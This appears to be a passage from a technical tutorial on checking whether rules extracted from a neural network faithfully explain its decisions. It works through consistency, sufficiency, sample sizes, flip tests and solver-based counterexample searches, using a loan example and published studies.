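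For a refused applicant under Rule 3, consistency is 180/300, or 60%. Sufficiency also includes the applicants under Rule 2 who meet Rule 3's condition, an income below 40,000 and debt above half of it. Of the 400 applicants under Rule 2, 100 meet this condition, and the network refuses 95 of them. Adding the 300 applicants under Rule 3 gives 400 who meet the condition. The network refuses 275 of these, so sufficiency is 275/400, or 69%.

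| Rule given | Network's output for this applicant | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | refuse | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | refuse | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| 3 | approve | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Default | approve | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Default | refuse | 6.3% | 7.4% |

(The table leaves out the few applicants whom the network treats differently from Rules 1 and 2.)

The two measures differ because the rules are in a fixed order. An applicant who meets the conditions of both Rule 2 and Rule 3 gets Rule 2 as the explanation. So in practice Rule 3 means "fewer than two missed payments, income below 40,000 and debt above half of income", although its text does not mention missed payments. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) points out that nobody can interpret a rule in an ordered list without understanding all the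 rules before it.

The default rule is the extreme case because, by the usual convention, it has no condition. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) follows this convention. Every applicant therefore meets the rule, and its sufficiency for an approved applicant is the network's overall approval rate, 92.6%. An applicant learns almost nothing from the explanation "no other rule applied", so a sufficiency above 90% does not show that a rule explains a decision well.

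For Rule 3, too, the higher figure makes the rule look better than it is, because it includes the 95 refusals of people with two or more missed payments. The network refuses 95% of the Rule 2 applicants who meet Rule 3's condition and 95% of those who don't (285 of 300), so those 95 refusals are poor evidence for Rule 3. A tester who wants to know how the rule works inside the list should use the 60%. The 69% is useful for judging what an applicant could infer from reading the rule by itself.

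In a decision tree the two measures are always equal, because each input reaches exactly one leaf. An analyst can make them equal for a rule list too by adding to each rule's condition the exclusions that the order implies. This makes the rules longer, but readers can understand each one without referring to the earlier rules.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ for the same rule. Dasgupta and colleagues, for example, used Anchors to explain a model's prediction that a 38-year-old farm worker earned no more than 50,000 dollars. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looks for a short condition under which the model nearly always gives the same output. With a loose setting, 2,364 people in the test set received the same rule as the farm worker, and the model gave all of them the same prediction, so consistency was 100%. But 7,438 people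 met the rule's condition, and the prediction was the same for 7,049 of them, so sufficiency was 95%. A stricter setting produced a narrower rule, which 53 people received. Its condition applied to 1,690 people, and sufficiency rose to 98%.

#### Scores for the whole rule set

Global consistency and global sufficiency are the averages of the single-input values over the evaluation distribution. For the loan rules, they are 94.8% and 94.6%. As with global fidelity, Rule 3 has little weight in either average.

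Global consistency can be understood through a guessing game. Suppose someone sees only which rule an applicant received and has to guess the network's output. The best strategy is to always guess the more common output for that rule. With the loan rules, this guess is wrong for 3.2% of applicants, the same as the disagreement rate, because each rule already states the more common output. If the person instead guesses at random, in proportion to how often each output occurs under the rule, the guess is wrong 5.2% of the time, which is exactly 1 minus global consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the error rate of random guessing is always between one and two times that of the best strategy.

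The game also shows a weakness of the measure, which ignores the rule's output. If a typing error changed Rule 3's output to "approve", the rule's consistency would not change, but its agreement with the network would drop from 60% to 40%. Consistency therefore has to be checked together with agreement.

With two outputs, the lowest possible global consistency is 50%, which occurs when the network approves half of the applicants the rule covers. Rule 3 averages 52% over its 300 applicants, so knowing that someone falls under it is little better than a coin toss for predicting the network's decision.

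### Estimating the two measures

A tester has a sample and not the whole population. Dasgupta and colleagues give an estimator that works for both measures:

1. Draw n inputs from the evaluation distribution. For each, record the rule given and the network's output.
2. For each input, find the others in the sample that got the same rule (for consistency) or that meet the rule's condition (for sufficiency).
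3. Calculate the share of those others that have the same network output as the input itself. If there are no others, enter zero.
4. Average the n results.

For one decision, the tester stops after step 3. For a refused applicant who falls under Rule 3, the sample of 10,000 contains 299 other applicants under the same rule. Of these, 179 were refused, so the estimate is 59.9%. The count leaves out the applicant because an input always agrees with itself, and including it would raise the estimate slightly here but a great deal for a rare rule.

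The error of the average has a bound. Let p_r be the share of inputs given rule r, and q_r the share that meet the test in step 2 for that rule. Then

mean squared error ≤ 4/n + (sum over rules of p_r × e^(−(n−1) q_r))²

The first term covers chance variation. The bracket covers inputs that have no companions, which step 3 scores as zero however good their explanations are. These zeros tend to make the estimate too low, and the error is largest when many explanations are rare. The loan rules are all common enough to make the bracket negligible. The typical error is at most about 2 percentage points with 10,000 applications and 20 points with 100.

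Estimating consistency takes more inputs as the number of different explanations grows. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as their own explanations, so that the true consistency was exactly 100%, and varied their size from 64 to 2,048 leaves. On census data, a small sample was enough for the smallest tree, but the largest needed 4,300 inputs before the estimate reached even 90%. That is about two inputs per leaf. If every leaf covered an equal share, the formula predicts that about 12% of the inputs would still be alone in their leaf, which roughly matches the result.

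Another experiment compared four ways of explaining a linear model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Each explanation consisted of one or more highlighted words, and each estimate used samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Words highlighted | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 69% | 71% |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 54% | 61% |
| The first word of the review | 37% | 48% |
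| Every word | 0% | 0% |

The ranking is sensible: the method with access to the model's weights did best, and arbitrarily choosing the first word did worse than Anchors. But the figures are too low. With two outputs, the true consistency cannot be below 50%, so the estimator must have produced the 37% figure by giving many zeros to words that occurred only once. For the method that highlights every word, the true values of both measures are 100%, but no two reviews were the same, so the estimator had no matching explanations to compare.

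#### Explanations that never repeat

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a larger sample does not always solve this problem, because some explanations cannot be verified from any finite sample. For example, a network might approve half of an infinite population of inputs and refuse the other half. One explainer gives every input a unique explanation, so its consistency is 100%. A second explainer divides the population into pairs of one approval and one refusal and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 50%. A finite random sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the tester cannot tell the two explainers apart.

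An explanation that applies to only one case is also of little use. The lender could explain each refusal by repeating the applicant's entire file, and no other applicant would contradict it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule is trivially precise if only the explained case meets its condition, so their method looks for the shortest condition that reaches a required precision, usually 95%. An explanation should tell the reader something about the network beyond the single output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* finds this idea throughout the literature, though authors rarely discuss it openly.

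One remedy is to make explanations coarser so that more of them are identical. SHAP, a method that gives each feature a numerical share of the credit for an output, is perfectly consistent in theory, because the shares add up to the output. On the census data, its estimated consistency was only 2%, because hardly any two people had identical numbers. Rounding the numbers to one decimal place raised the estimate to 95%. On a chess data set, the same rounding left the estimate at zero, but keeping only the sign of each number raised it to 33%. Any such score applies only to the simplified explanation, so the lender would have to give applicants that version.

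Extracted rule sets have an advantage here because the same rules recur constantly when, for example, 10,000 applicants share only four. Even a few hundred rules would be manageable. This is a practical reason to prefer short rule sets, apart from their readability.

#### Results for a different population

Both measures depend on the population whose decisions are being explained. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations, one containing most of the people in the lower income class and the other most of those in the higher. They tested four explanation methods on the same kind of model. Every method's consistency differed between the two populations. Anchors was the most consistent method in one, at 93.4%, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 88.5%.

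The same effect can occur with the loan rules even if the network doesn't change. Suppose a new branch has twice as many applicants who meet the conditions of both Rule 2 and Rule 3, and everything else stays the same. The network now refuses 190 of these 200 applicants. Rule 3's sufficiency rises from 69% to 74% even though the rule has not improved, and its consistency remains 60%. A lender that starts to serve different customers should repeat the tests on the new customers' applications.

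### How many inputs a rule needs

A tester measures agreement on a sample but wants to know the rate for all future applications. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) calls the first "fidelity" and the second "probabilistic fidelity", and derives how large a sample has to be to estimate the second from the first. Its formula includes the logarithm of the number of trees the learner could have chosen, because the tree is judged on the same examples that helped to select it. The calculation is much simpler for a single rule tested on fresh inputs.

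If the network disagrees with a rule on a share d of the inputs the rule covers, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent cases is (1 − d)^n. This falls to 5% when d is about 3/n, so after n cases without a disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 300 cases covered by the rule without a disagreement. If there is one disagreement, the tester needs about 474 cases.

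The cases have to fall under the rule in question. With random applications, the tester must divide by the rule's coverage:

| Rule | Coverage | Random inputs needed, no disagreements | Random inputs needed, one disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 430 | 680 |
| 2 | 4% | 7,500 | 11,850 |
| 3 | 3% | 10,000 | 15,800 |
| Default | 23% | 1,300 | 2,060 |
| A rule for one case in 1,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 474,000 |

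These figures are averages, so a random sample of 10,000 might easily contain only 280 applicants under Rule 3. The tester would need a sample of about 11,000 to be 95% sure of getting 300. So the analyst's sample in the loan example was barely large enough to pass Rule 3 even if the rule had been perfect. Finding out that a rule is bad takes far fewer cases. If the network disagrees 40% of the time, as it does with Rule 3, ten cases will include at least one disagreement more than 99% of the time.

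Estimating a rate that isn't close to zero requires a different calculation. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the number of cases needed under one rule grows with the inverse square of the error the tester will tolerate. By the inequality they use, about 600 cases are enough to estimate Rule 3's consistency to within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. Because Rule 3 covers only 3% of applications, getting 600 cases takes about 20,000 random applications.

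A rule's condition is easy to check without the network, so the tester can search the lender's files for applications that fall under Rule 3 and send only those to the network. This takes 300 queries instead of the 10,000 that untargeted sampling would need, which matters when each query costs money or the lender limits the number of queries. Targeted sampling does not help if the files contain too few applications that fall under the rule, as often happens with a rule that covers one case in 1,000.

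The tester can then generate inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features named in the condition fixed and fill in all the others from randomly chosen rows of real data. This produces as many cases as the tester needs, but it breaks the links between features. An applicant with an income of 31,000 might be given the savings and mortgage of someone who earns 150,000. The network may behave differently on such applicants than on real ones, so the tester should report results from generated inputs separately. The right population also depends on the measure. The tester must exclude people with two or more missed payments to estimate consistency for Rule 3, but include them to estimate sufficiency.

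### Checking a rule without access to the network

Applicants who cannot query the network can still compare the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a group of users, or an outside auditor, who see only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases. Each explanation consists of a region of inputs and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the network there. An if-then rule fits this description because its condition defines the region and its classifier gives the same output everywhere in it.

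The local loss at x is the share of inputs in the region on which the simple classifier and the network disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, and tries to estimate how many people have explanations whose loss exceeds it. The auditor doesn't average the losses because a few terrible explanations could give the same average as many mediocre ones.

The number of cases the auditor needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population inside the smallest region. With many fewer cases, any auditing method has at least a one in three chance of a wrong answer for some networks and explanations, even when every region is a simple box with one output. As with the estimator above, this is because the auditor has nothing to compare in a region that contains only one observed case.

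For the loan rules, λ is a manageable 4%, because the conditions of Rules 2 and 3 each fit 400 of the 10,000 applicants. For explanations tailored to individual cases, λ can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d features in which any linear explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 30 features, that limit is about one person in 69 trillion. They acknowledge that rules of the Anchors type can be auditable when the data is a table with few features.

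The result also depends on who joins the group. Lenders mostly explain refusals, so suppose only refused applicants pool their letters. Everyone in the group who was given Rule 3 was refused, so the group finds a consistency of 100%. The 120 people who contradict the rule are missing from the group because they got their loans. The group would need the incomes and debts of approved applicants to find them.

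A good result also doesn't prove that the lender is honest. The lender controls both the network and the explanations, so it could choose rules that match the network's outputs well but mislead people about the reasons for its decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, when the data has many features, the only solution is an independent auditor with more access to the model than its users have.

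## Testing a rule on inputs close to the decision

Agreement on a single application is not enough to show that a rule explains the network's decision, because people also use an explanation to predict other decisions. Suppose an applicant has an income of 39,000, debts of 20,280 (52% of income) and no missed payments. The network refuses the application, and so does Rule 3, because the income is below 40,000 and the debt is more than half of it. Anyone who reads the four rules will conclude that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, since Rule 1 approves people with that income and no missed payments. But the network refuses this applicant at every income below 46,000, so it will refuse again if the applicant finds better-paid work and reapplies with an income of 41,000.

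In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) argue that a good explanation must correctly state what would have happened if things had been different. They cite a review of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A refused applicant, for example, wants to know why they were refused instead of approved.

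A lender could correctly point out that Rule 3 alone implies nothing about people who don't meet its condition. But the rule set as a whole gives an output for every application, and its output for this applicant at 40,000 is wrong.

### The neighbourhood test and the flip test

A neighbourhood test measures how often the rules and the network agree on inputs near the case. A flip test finds the smallest change that alters each model's output and compares the two changes. A tester can run them together:

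1. Decide which features may change, how to measure distance and how far from the case to go.
2. Divide the area around the case into rings by distance, and collect inputs for each ring, either by generating them or by taking real records.
3. Remove impossible inputs, such as negative debts.
4. Run the remaining inputs through the rules and the network, and calculate agreement for each ring.
5. Go back to the case and change one feature in small steps, holding the others fixed, until the network's output flips. Do the same with the rules, and repeat for every feature that may change.
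6. Compare the two flip points for each feature.

The result for the applicant is easy to work out if only income changes and debt stays at 20,280. Suppose the network approves every income of 46,000 or more, and the test incomes are evenly spread.

| Distance from 39,000 | Incomes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 38,000 to 40,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 to 7,000 | 32,000 to 38,000 and 40,000 to 46,000 | 50% |
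| 7,000 to 20,000 | 19,000 to 32,000 and 46,000 to 59,000 | 100% |
| All | 19,000 to 59,000 | 85% |

A tester who stayed within 1,000 of the applicant's income would find no fault with the rules. The overall figure of 85% is little more helpful, because all the disagreements lie between 40,000 and 46,000, where the applicant's next income is most likely to be. The flip test reveals the problem directly. The rules require 1,000 more in income and the network requires 7,000 more, so the rules are off by 6,000. The direction of the error also matters, because rules that flip too early encourage applications the network would reject, and rules that flip too late discourage people it would approve.

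The tester needs 14 queries to reach the network's flip point in steps of 500. Repeatedly halving the range between 39,000 and 59,000 takes about seven, but it can miss the nearest flip if the network's output changes more than once within that range. Raising the income also lowers the ratio of debt to income. If the network receives that ratio as a separate input, the tester has to recalculate it at every step to keep the figures in the application consistent.

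White and d'Avila Garcez ran flip tests on regression formulas fitted to a network's outputs around single cases. They counted a formula's flip point as correct if it was within 0.25 of the network's, on features rescaled to a common unit. In one run on census data, the formulas explained 97% of the variation in the network's outputs nearby and gave the right class 98% of the time, but only 59% of their flip points were correct. LIME did worse. On a data set about credit card defaults, its formulas gave the right class more than 94% of the time but the right flip point only 12% of the time. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME's designers did not intend it to predict flips, but its users may well assume that it does.

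They also found that adding the network's actual flip points to the data used for fitting partly fixed the problem. On diabetes data, this raised the share of correct flip points from 57% to 77%. An analyst could try the same with rules.

### Distance and radius

When several features can change at once, the smallest change depends on how the tester measures distance. The applicant could also satisfy the rules by paying off 780. This brings the debt down to exactly half of income, so Rule 3 no longer applies and the default rule approves. *ReasonX* offers two measures. One adds up the changes in all the features, and the other takes only the largest change. The tool rescales the features first, but this example uses unscaled amounts of money. The smallest change that flips the rules' decision is the repayment of 780 under the first measure. Under the second, it is a raise of 520 together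 with a repayment of 520, which also brings the debt to half of income. The tester should submit both altered applications to the network.

Features in different units need a common scale. *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, counts any difference in category as 1, and averages the results. If incomes in the lender's files run from 0 to 200,000, the applicant's shortfall of 7,000 counts as 0.035, while a change from one type of job to another counts as 1. The inner rings would then contain people with quite different incomes but nobody with a different type of job, which a tester may want but should choose deliberately.

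For features with only two values, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) makes inputs exponentially less likely to be drawn as more of their features differ from the case. If h features differ, the probability of drawing the input is proportional to e^(−σh), so each feature changes independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). With σ = 0, each feature has a 50% chance of changing, and all inputs are equally likely. With σ = 2, the chance is about 12%.

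The radius is harder to choose. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) defined local fidelity as agreement within a given radius of the case, with the radius measured as a percentage of the distance from the case to the farthest point in the data. When they tested LIME on artificial data, agreement was clearly worse within small radii than within large ones. They thought features that matter across the whole data set had hidden those that matter only near the case. Extracted rules could miss local features for the same reason, because they are fitted to the whole population.

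LIME's default settings make this likely. LIME gives nearby inputs more weight, but the weight falls off over a distance of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 2.7 standard deviations for 13 features. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) consider this width too large to be local. For a network trained on wine data, they found a typical error in LIME's probabilities of 0.06 at a width of 0.1 and 0.50 at the default width.

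This result doesn't necessarily contradict Laugel and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because the two studies measured different things. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a new formula for each width and tested it at that width, while Laugel and colleagues fitted one formula and tested it at several radii. Testing a rule set is closer to Laugel and colleagues' method, because the rules are fixed before the test begins. Also, the network's probability hardly changes within a very small neighbourhood, so almost any constant would fit there.

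Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, account for neighbourhoods where the network's output is easy to predict by using R², which equals skill measured against the network's average output in each neighbourhood. R² is undefined if the output is constant throughout a neighbourhood, which is a sign that the radius is too small.

A flip test can also fail to find a flip because the radius is too small. In one experiment with *ReasonX*, small trees fitted to generated neighbours agreed with a model of German credit data 95.2% of the time, but for 35% of applicants the tool found no change that would flip the output. *ReasonX* suggests that some neighbourhoods were too narrow to cross the boundary between approval and refusal.

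The outer radius should therefore lie beyond the flip points of both models, which for the applicant means more than 7,000 of income. Within that limit, the test can use several radii. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) fits 500 explanations at each of a range of radii and finds that both their accuracy and the weight they give to each feature change with the radius. For rules, reporting agreement separately for each ring similarly shows how agreement changes with distance from the input.

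Each ring needs enough inputs. With ten features, nearly all inputs spread evenly through a ball around the case will be close to the ball's surface, and only one in 1,024 will be within half the radius. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random direction first and then drawing the distance separately. To get the direction, they take a random number for each feature and scale the result to length 1. A tester can use this method to fill every ring with the 300 inputs that a 1% limit on disagreement requires.

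### Burger's experiment at the boundary

Burger measured how agreement changes with distance from the case, using 2,000 artificial points in two interlocking crescents (a standard test known as two moons). A network with two hidden layers of 50 units learned to tell the crescents apart. Burger then chose 50 random cases where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, almost exactly on its boundary.

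Burger drew 3,000 inputs around each case from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on them. Burger then compared the two models' probabilities on another 4,500 inputs, measuring skill against a constant forecast equal to the network's average probability on the inputs used for fitting.

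| Distance from the case | Share of inputs | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 33 percentage points in the regressions' estimates of the network's probability near the case, and 23 points overall. The overall error is lower because nearly four fifths of the inputs were in the outer ring. Adding features would make this imbalance much worse. With five features instead of two, the same distribution would put only about one input in 8,000 within 0.3 of the case.

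The experiment used local logistic regressions, not rules, and Burger chose cases where a good fit is hardest. At the boundary, the network's probability changes quickly and the boundary curves, while a logistic regression's boundary is always straight. Far from the boundary, a network's probability often stays close to 0 or 1, which is much easier to imitate. The doubling of the error therefore doesn't show how inaccurate extracted rules are for a typical applicant. But borderline applicants can most easily change the outcome, so errors near the boundary do the most harm to anyone who acts on an explanation.

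Burger also compared using the network's decisions with using its probabilities. The choice made almost no difference when training the regressions but a large difference when scoring them. In the inner ring, the error was 0.20 against the decisions and 0.11 against the probabilities.

An extracted rule usually gives only a decision. The tester can add a probability by averaging the network's probabilities over the inputs the rule covers, and then score both the decision and the probability. The flip test should use decisions, since an applicant either gets a loan or doesn't.

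### Impossible applicants

Many generated inputs could not occur in reality. In a second experiment, Burger took five numbers from US census records: age, level of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Burger generated 5,000 altered records around each of 250 people and checked them for physical impossibilities, such as a negative capital gain or a week of more than 168 working hours. At least one impossibility appeared in 72.9% of the altered records when Burger added independent Gaussian noise to each number, and in 73.2% when the noise preserved the correlations between the numbers.

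This happens because a person with no capital gains or losses has a zero for both, and symmetrical noise makes each value negative half the time. With independent noise, at least one of the two becomes negative in three quarters of the altered records. Preserving correlations does not prevent negative values, because a Gaussian distribution always extends below zero.

Correlated noise produces fewer combinations that are possible but unlikely than independent noise does. In breast cancer data, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise produced 66% unusual pairs and correlated noise 12%, by a standard that would flag about 10% of real measurements as unusual. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both methods produced about 7%.

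Generated inputs can also make a test of rules unreliable if they contain fractions where the real data has whole numbers. Burger tried LIME's own generator on a different mix of census features. It broke physical constraints only 0.2% of the time, but 99.9% of its altered records contained such a fraction. A generated loan applicant with 0.3 missed payments meets neither the condition "no missed payments" in Rule 1 nor the condition "two or more" in Rule 2. With an income of 50,000, this impossible applicant would fall under the default rule, and the tester would score the wrong rule.

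Burger's remedy was to stop inventing records. For each person, Burger found the 150 nearest real records and drew whole records from among them at random. None of these broke a constraint, and every combination of values had occurred in real life. This has several costs:

- Drawing 5,000 times from 150 records gives at most 150 different inputs, so the test is less precise than the number of draws suggests.
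- For an unusual applicant, the nearest real records may be a long way off.
- Real neighbours usually differ in several features at once, so they cannot show what a raise alone would do.
- The tester needs access to the records.

*ReasonX* tests a rule without records by drawing 10,000 inputs uniformly from the region where the rule predicts that the output will flip, then counting how often the model's output does flip. According to the paper, even a tester with data may have too few records in that region. But uniform sampling ignores correlations between features, so the result may not hold for real people.

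Real records are best for finding out whether a rule describes how the network treats people like the applicant. They also allow a simple check based on what Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call regularity, which is whether close neighbours get similar explanations. A neighbour with an income of 40,500 and the same debts as the applicant is approved under Rule 1, while the applicant is refused under Rule 3. The network refuses both, so the sharp difference exists only in the rules.

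Asking what would have changed the decision requires hypothetical inputs, and the tester must make sure they are possible. *ReasonX* lets users set constraints on these inputs: a birthplace stays the same, an age can only increase, and an amount in dollars changes only when the amount in euros does. For the loan test, the tester would also want whole numbers of missed payments and no negative debts.

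The method of generating inputs can change an explanation as well as its score. In a third experiment, Burger fitted LIME's linear models to a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) trained on census data, and tested them on the 50 nearest real records not used in the fitting. The models' squared disagreement with the forest was 0.017 when they were fitted using LIME's own inputs and 0.006 using resampled real ones. The most important feature differed between the two versions in 90% of cases. Burger warns that the two sets of inputs differed in several ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one difference.

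Shuffling each feature's values among the resampled records, which breaks the links between features, hardly affected agreement. But it changed which feature was most important in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% for drawing a new sample. Good agreement on nearby inputs therefore doesn't show which features the network relies on. Finding out requires changing features one at a time to test the stated reason.

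### Flip tests on rules

Gagliardi and colleagues applied a flip test to rules directly. Their method, RaMiCo, pairs cases that belong to different classes, copies one feature's value from one case to the other, and checks whether the model's output changes. It pools the successful swaps into rules such as "if age increases from about 30 to about 35, the output changes from 0 to 1". To test the rules for a given case, they make the changes the rules specify and check whether the model gives the predicted output.

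The experiments compared RaMiCo with LORE and a TREPAN-style decision tree on five data sets and two kinds of model. The table gives the share of successful flips for the neural networks on three of the data sets, and the average over all data sets and both kinds of model.

| Rules from | Census incomes | Customer churn | Car ratings | Average, all data and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaMiCo | 67.1% | 45.2% | 80.9% | 73.7% |
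| TREPAN-style tree | 54.0% | 42.8% | 91.8% | 70.2% |
| LORE | 56.0% | 36.6% | 69.6% | 61.3% |

These are poor results for anyone who wants to act on a rule. On average, even the best method's advice failed in about one case in four, and for customer churn it failed more often than it worked. Gagliardi and colleagues measured success on the data used to train the models, so the advice might fail more often on new cases. They also note that success rises when the tester applies more rules at once, but this makes the advice longer and harder to follow. The tree did best on the car data, where every feature is a category, so no threshold can be slightly off.

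A flip test can miss an error if it changes the input too much. The TREPAN-style method looks for flips by raising a feature by one standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, this step moves the applicant from 39,000 to 59,000, past both flip points. The rules and the network would both switch to approval, and the test would miss the error of 6,000. When a rule has a threshold, a flip test should therefore start just beyond it.

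RaMiCo also checks whether its altered cases are plausible, using a model that scores how easily a case can be separated from the rest of the data. Most scores were close to those of ordinary cases, partly because the method changes only one feature at a time. Swaps between randomly chosen cases produced the least plausible cases.

Dembinsky and colleagues list two related measures in their review. The first breaks a rule's condition and either counts how often the model's output changes or adds up the change in its probability. The network still refuses the applicant at an income of 40,000, which breaks the condition of Rule 3. Its probability of approval may have risen, so the version based on probabilities could give the rule some credit even though the decision didn't change. The second measure compares agreement on the original inputs with agreement on slightly altered copies. A large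 drop suggests that the rules fit the records used to extract them better than they fit the network.

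## Searching for inputs that break a rule

Sampling estimates how often the network's output matches a rule's, but even 300 cases without a mismatch only show that the true mismatch rate is probably below 1%. A tester can instead search for a counterexample, an input that meets the rule's condition but for which the network gives a different output than the rule. A single counterexample proves that the rule has exceptions. The flip test has already produced one for Rule 1. The network rejects an applicant with an income of 41,000, debts of 20,280 and no missed payments.

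Searching stored records takes the least computation. A guided search builds new inputs and can reach cases that the records don't contain. A solver is the strongest method because it can also prove that no counterexample exists.

### Stored records and guided search

The tester can scan stored records by running those that meet the rule's condition through the network and listing any where the network's decision differs from the rule's. In the lender's files, finding a counterexample takes two or three records on average for Rule 3 and about 200 for Rule 1. These counterexamples are real applications, so nobody can dismiss them as impossible. But a rule that covers only 40 records may pass the test because none of the 40 has the combination of details that would break it.

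In a guided search, the tester starts from an input that meets the rule's condition and changes it step by step, keeping the condition true and favoring changes that lower the network's probability for the rule's output. Suppose the network approves an application with an income of 52,000, the same debts of 20,280 and no missed payments. Lowering the income brings the application closer to refusal, and just below 46,000 the search finds a counterexample to Rule 1. A tester who has the network's weights can calculate which small change lowers the probability fastest, which makes the search much quicker when there are many features.

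A guided search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence for the rule. The search may have started in the wrong place, or stopped at an input where every small change led further from a counterexample although a larger change would have produced one.

### How a solver tests a rule

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. The tester gives it three things:

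1. the model, written as constraints that link inputs to outputs
2. the rule's condition
3. the requirement that the output differ from the one the rule states.

Any solution to the constraints is a counterexample to the rule. If there is no solution, the rule holds for every possible input. The tester needs to know the model's internal structure to write the constraints, so querying the model is not enough.

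*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Its model sorts animals into seven classes using boosted trees, a method that adds up scores from many small decision trees. This model has only one tree per class, and each tree tests one condition. The model picks the class with the highest score.

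| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
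| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors, the method that looks for short conditions with high precision, explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins: reptile". A toad also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. According to the scores in the table, a chicken would meet them too, but the model classifies it as a bird. The model never uses two of the four features in the rule, hair and teeth.

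The solver's version of this model is a list of statements such as "if the animal has a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547". The tester adds the four conditions and asks the solver for an animal that scores higher for some other class than for reptile. The toad is one solution. Scanning the original data would also have found it, but could not have proved that a better rule has no exceptions.

### Dropping conditions one at a time

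A solver can also build a rule that always holds. The procedure starts with the complete description of the case, which is trivially sufficient for the decision. It then tries removing one feature at a time, and restores the feature if the solver finds a counterexample without it.

For the pit viper, only the seven features in the table can matter. The rule can omit venom, because a non-venomous snake still scores −0.0445 for reptile, which is higher than −0.0537 for mammal. It must then keep the tail, because a non-venomous animal without a tail could score 0.0079 for amphibian. It must also keep the other five features, since changing any one of them would give some other class more than 0.1. The resulting rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

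The rule is minimal, meaning that removing any condition would make it false, but it is not the only minimal rule. Had the procedure tested the tail before the venom, it would have dropped the tail and kept the venom, because a venomous animal scores 0.0290 for reptile and no tailless animal scores more than 0.0079 for amphibian. Either feature can be dropped if the other stays fixed, but if both are dropped, the rule also covers the toad. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scaling up these methods, makes the general point that it is unsound to drop several features together after checking each one only on its own.

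The number of conditions depends on the case. For a bear, the same model needs only "gives milk", because the mammal score of 0.3615 is higher than any other class can get.

Ignatiev and colleagues use a small variation to repair a broken rule. The procedure tries to drop the features outside the original rule first and the rule's own conditions last, to keep as many of those conditions as it can. Repairing the pit viper rule this way gives the same six conditions, two of which, no milk and no fins, come from the original. The repaired rule may still differ from the original more than necessary, because finding the smallest possible repair is much harder.

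### Testing Anchors and LIME

The same paper tested explanations on a larger scale, with five data sets and boosted trees (50 per class, each up to three questions deep). For every distinct record, the researchers generated one explanation with Anchors and another with LIME, then used the solver to search for a counterexample to each. LIME scores features instead of giving rules, so they turned its top-scoring features into a rule with as many conditions as a proved rule for the same record.

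| Data | Anchors rules with a counterexample | LIME rules with a counterexample | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, proved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
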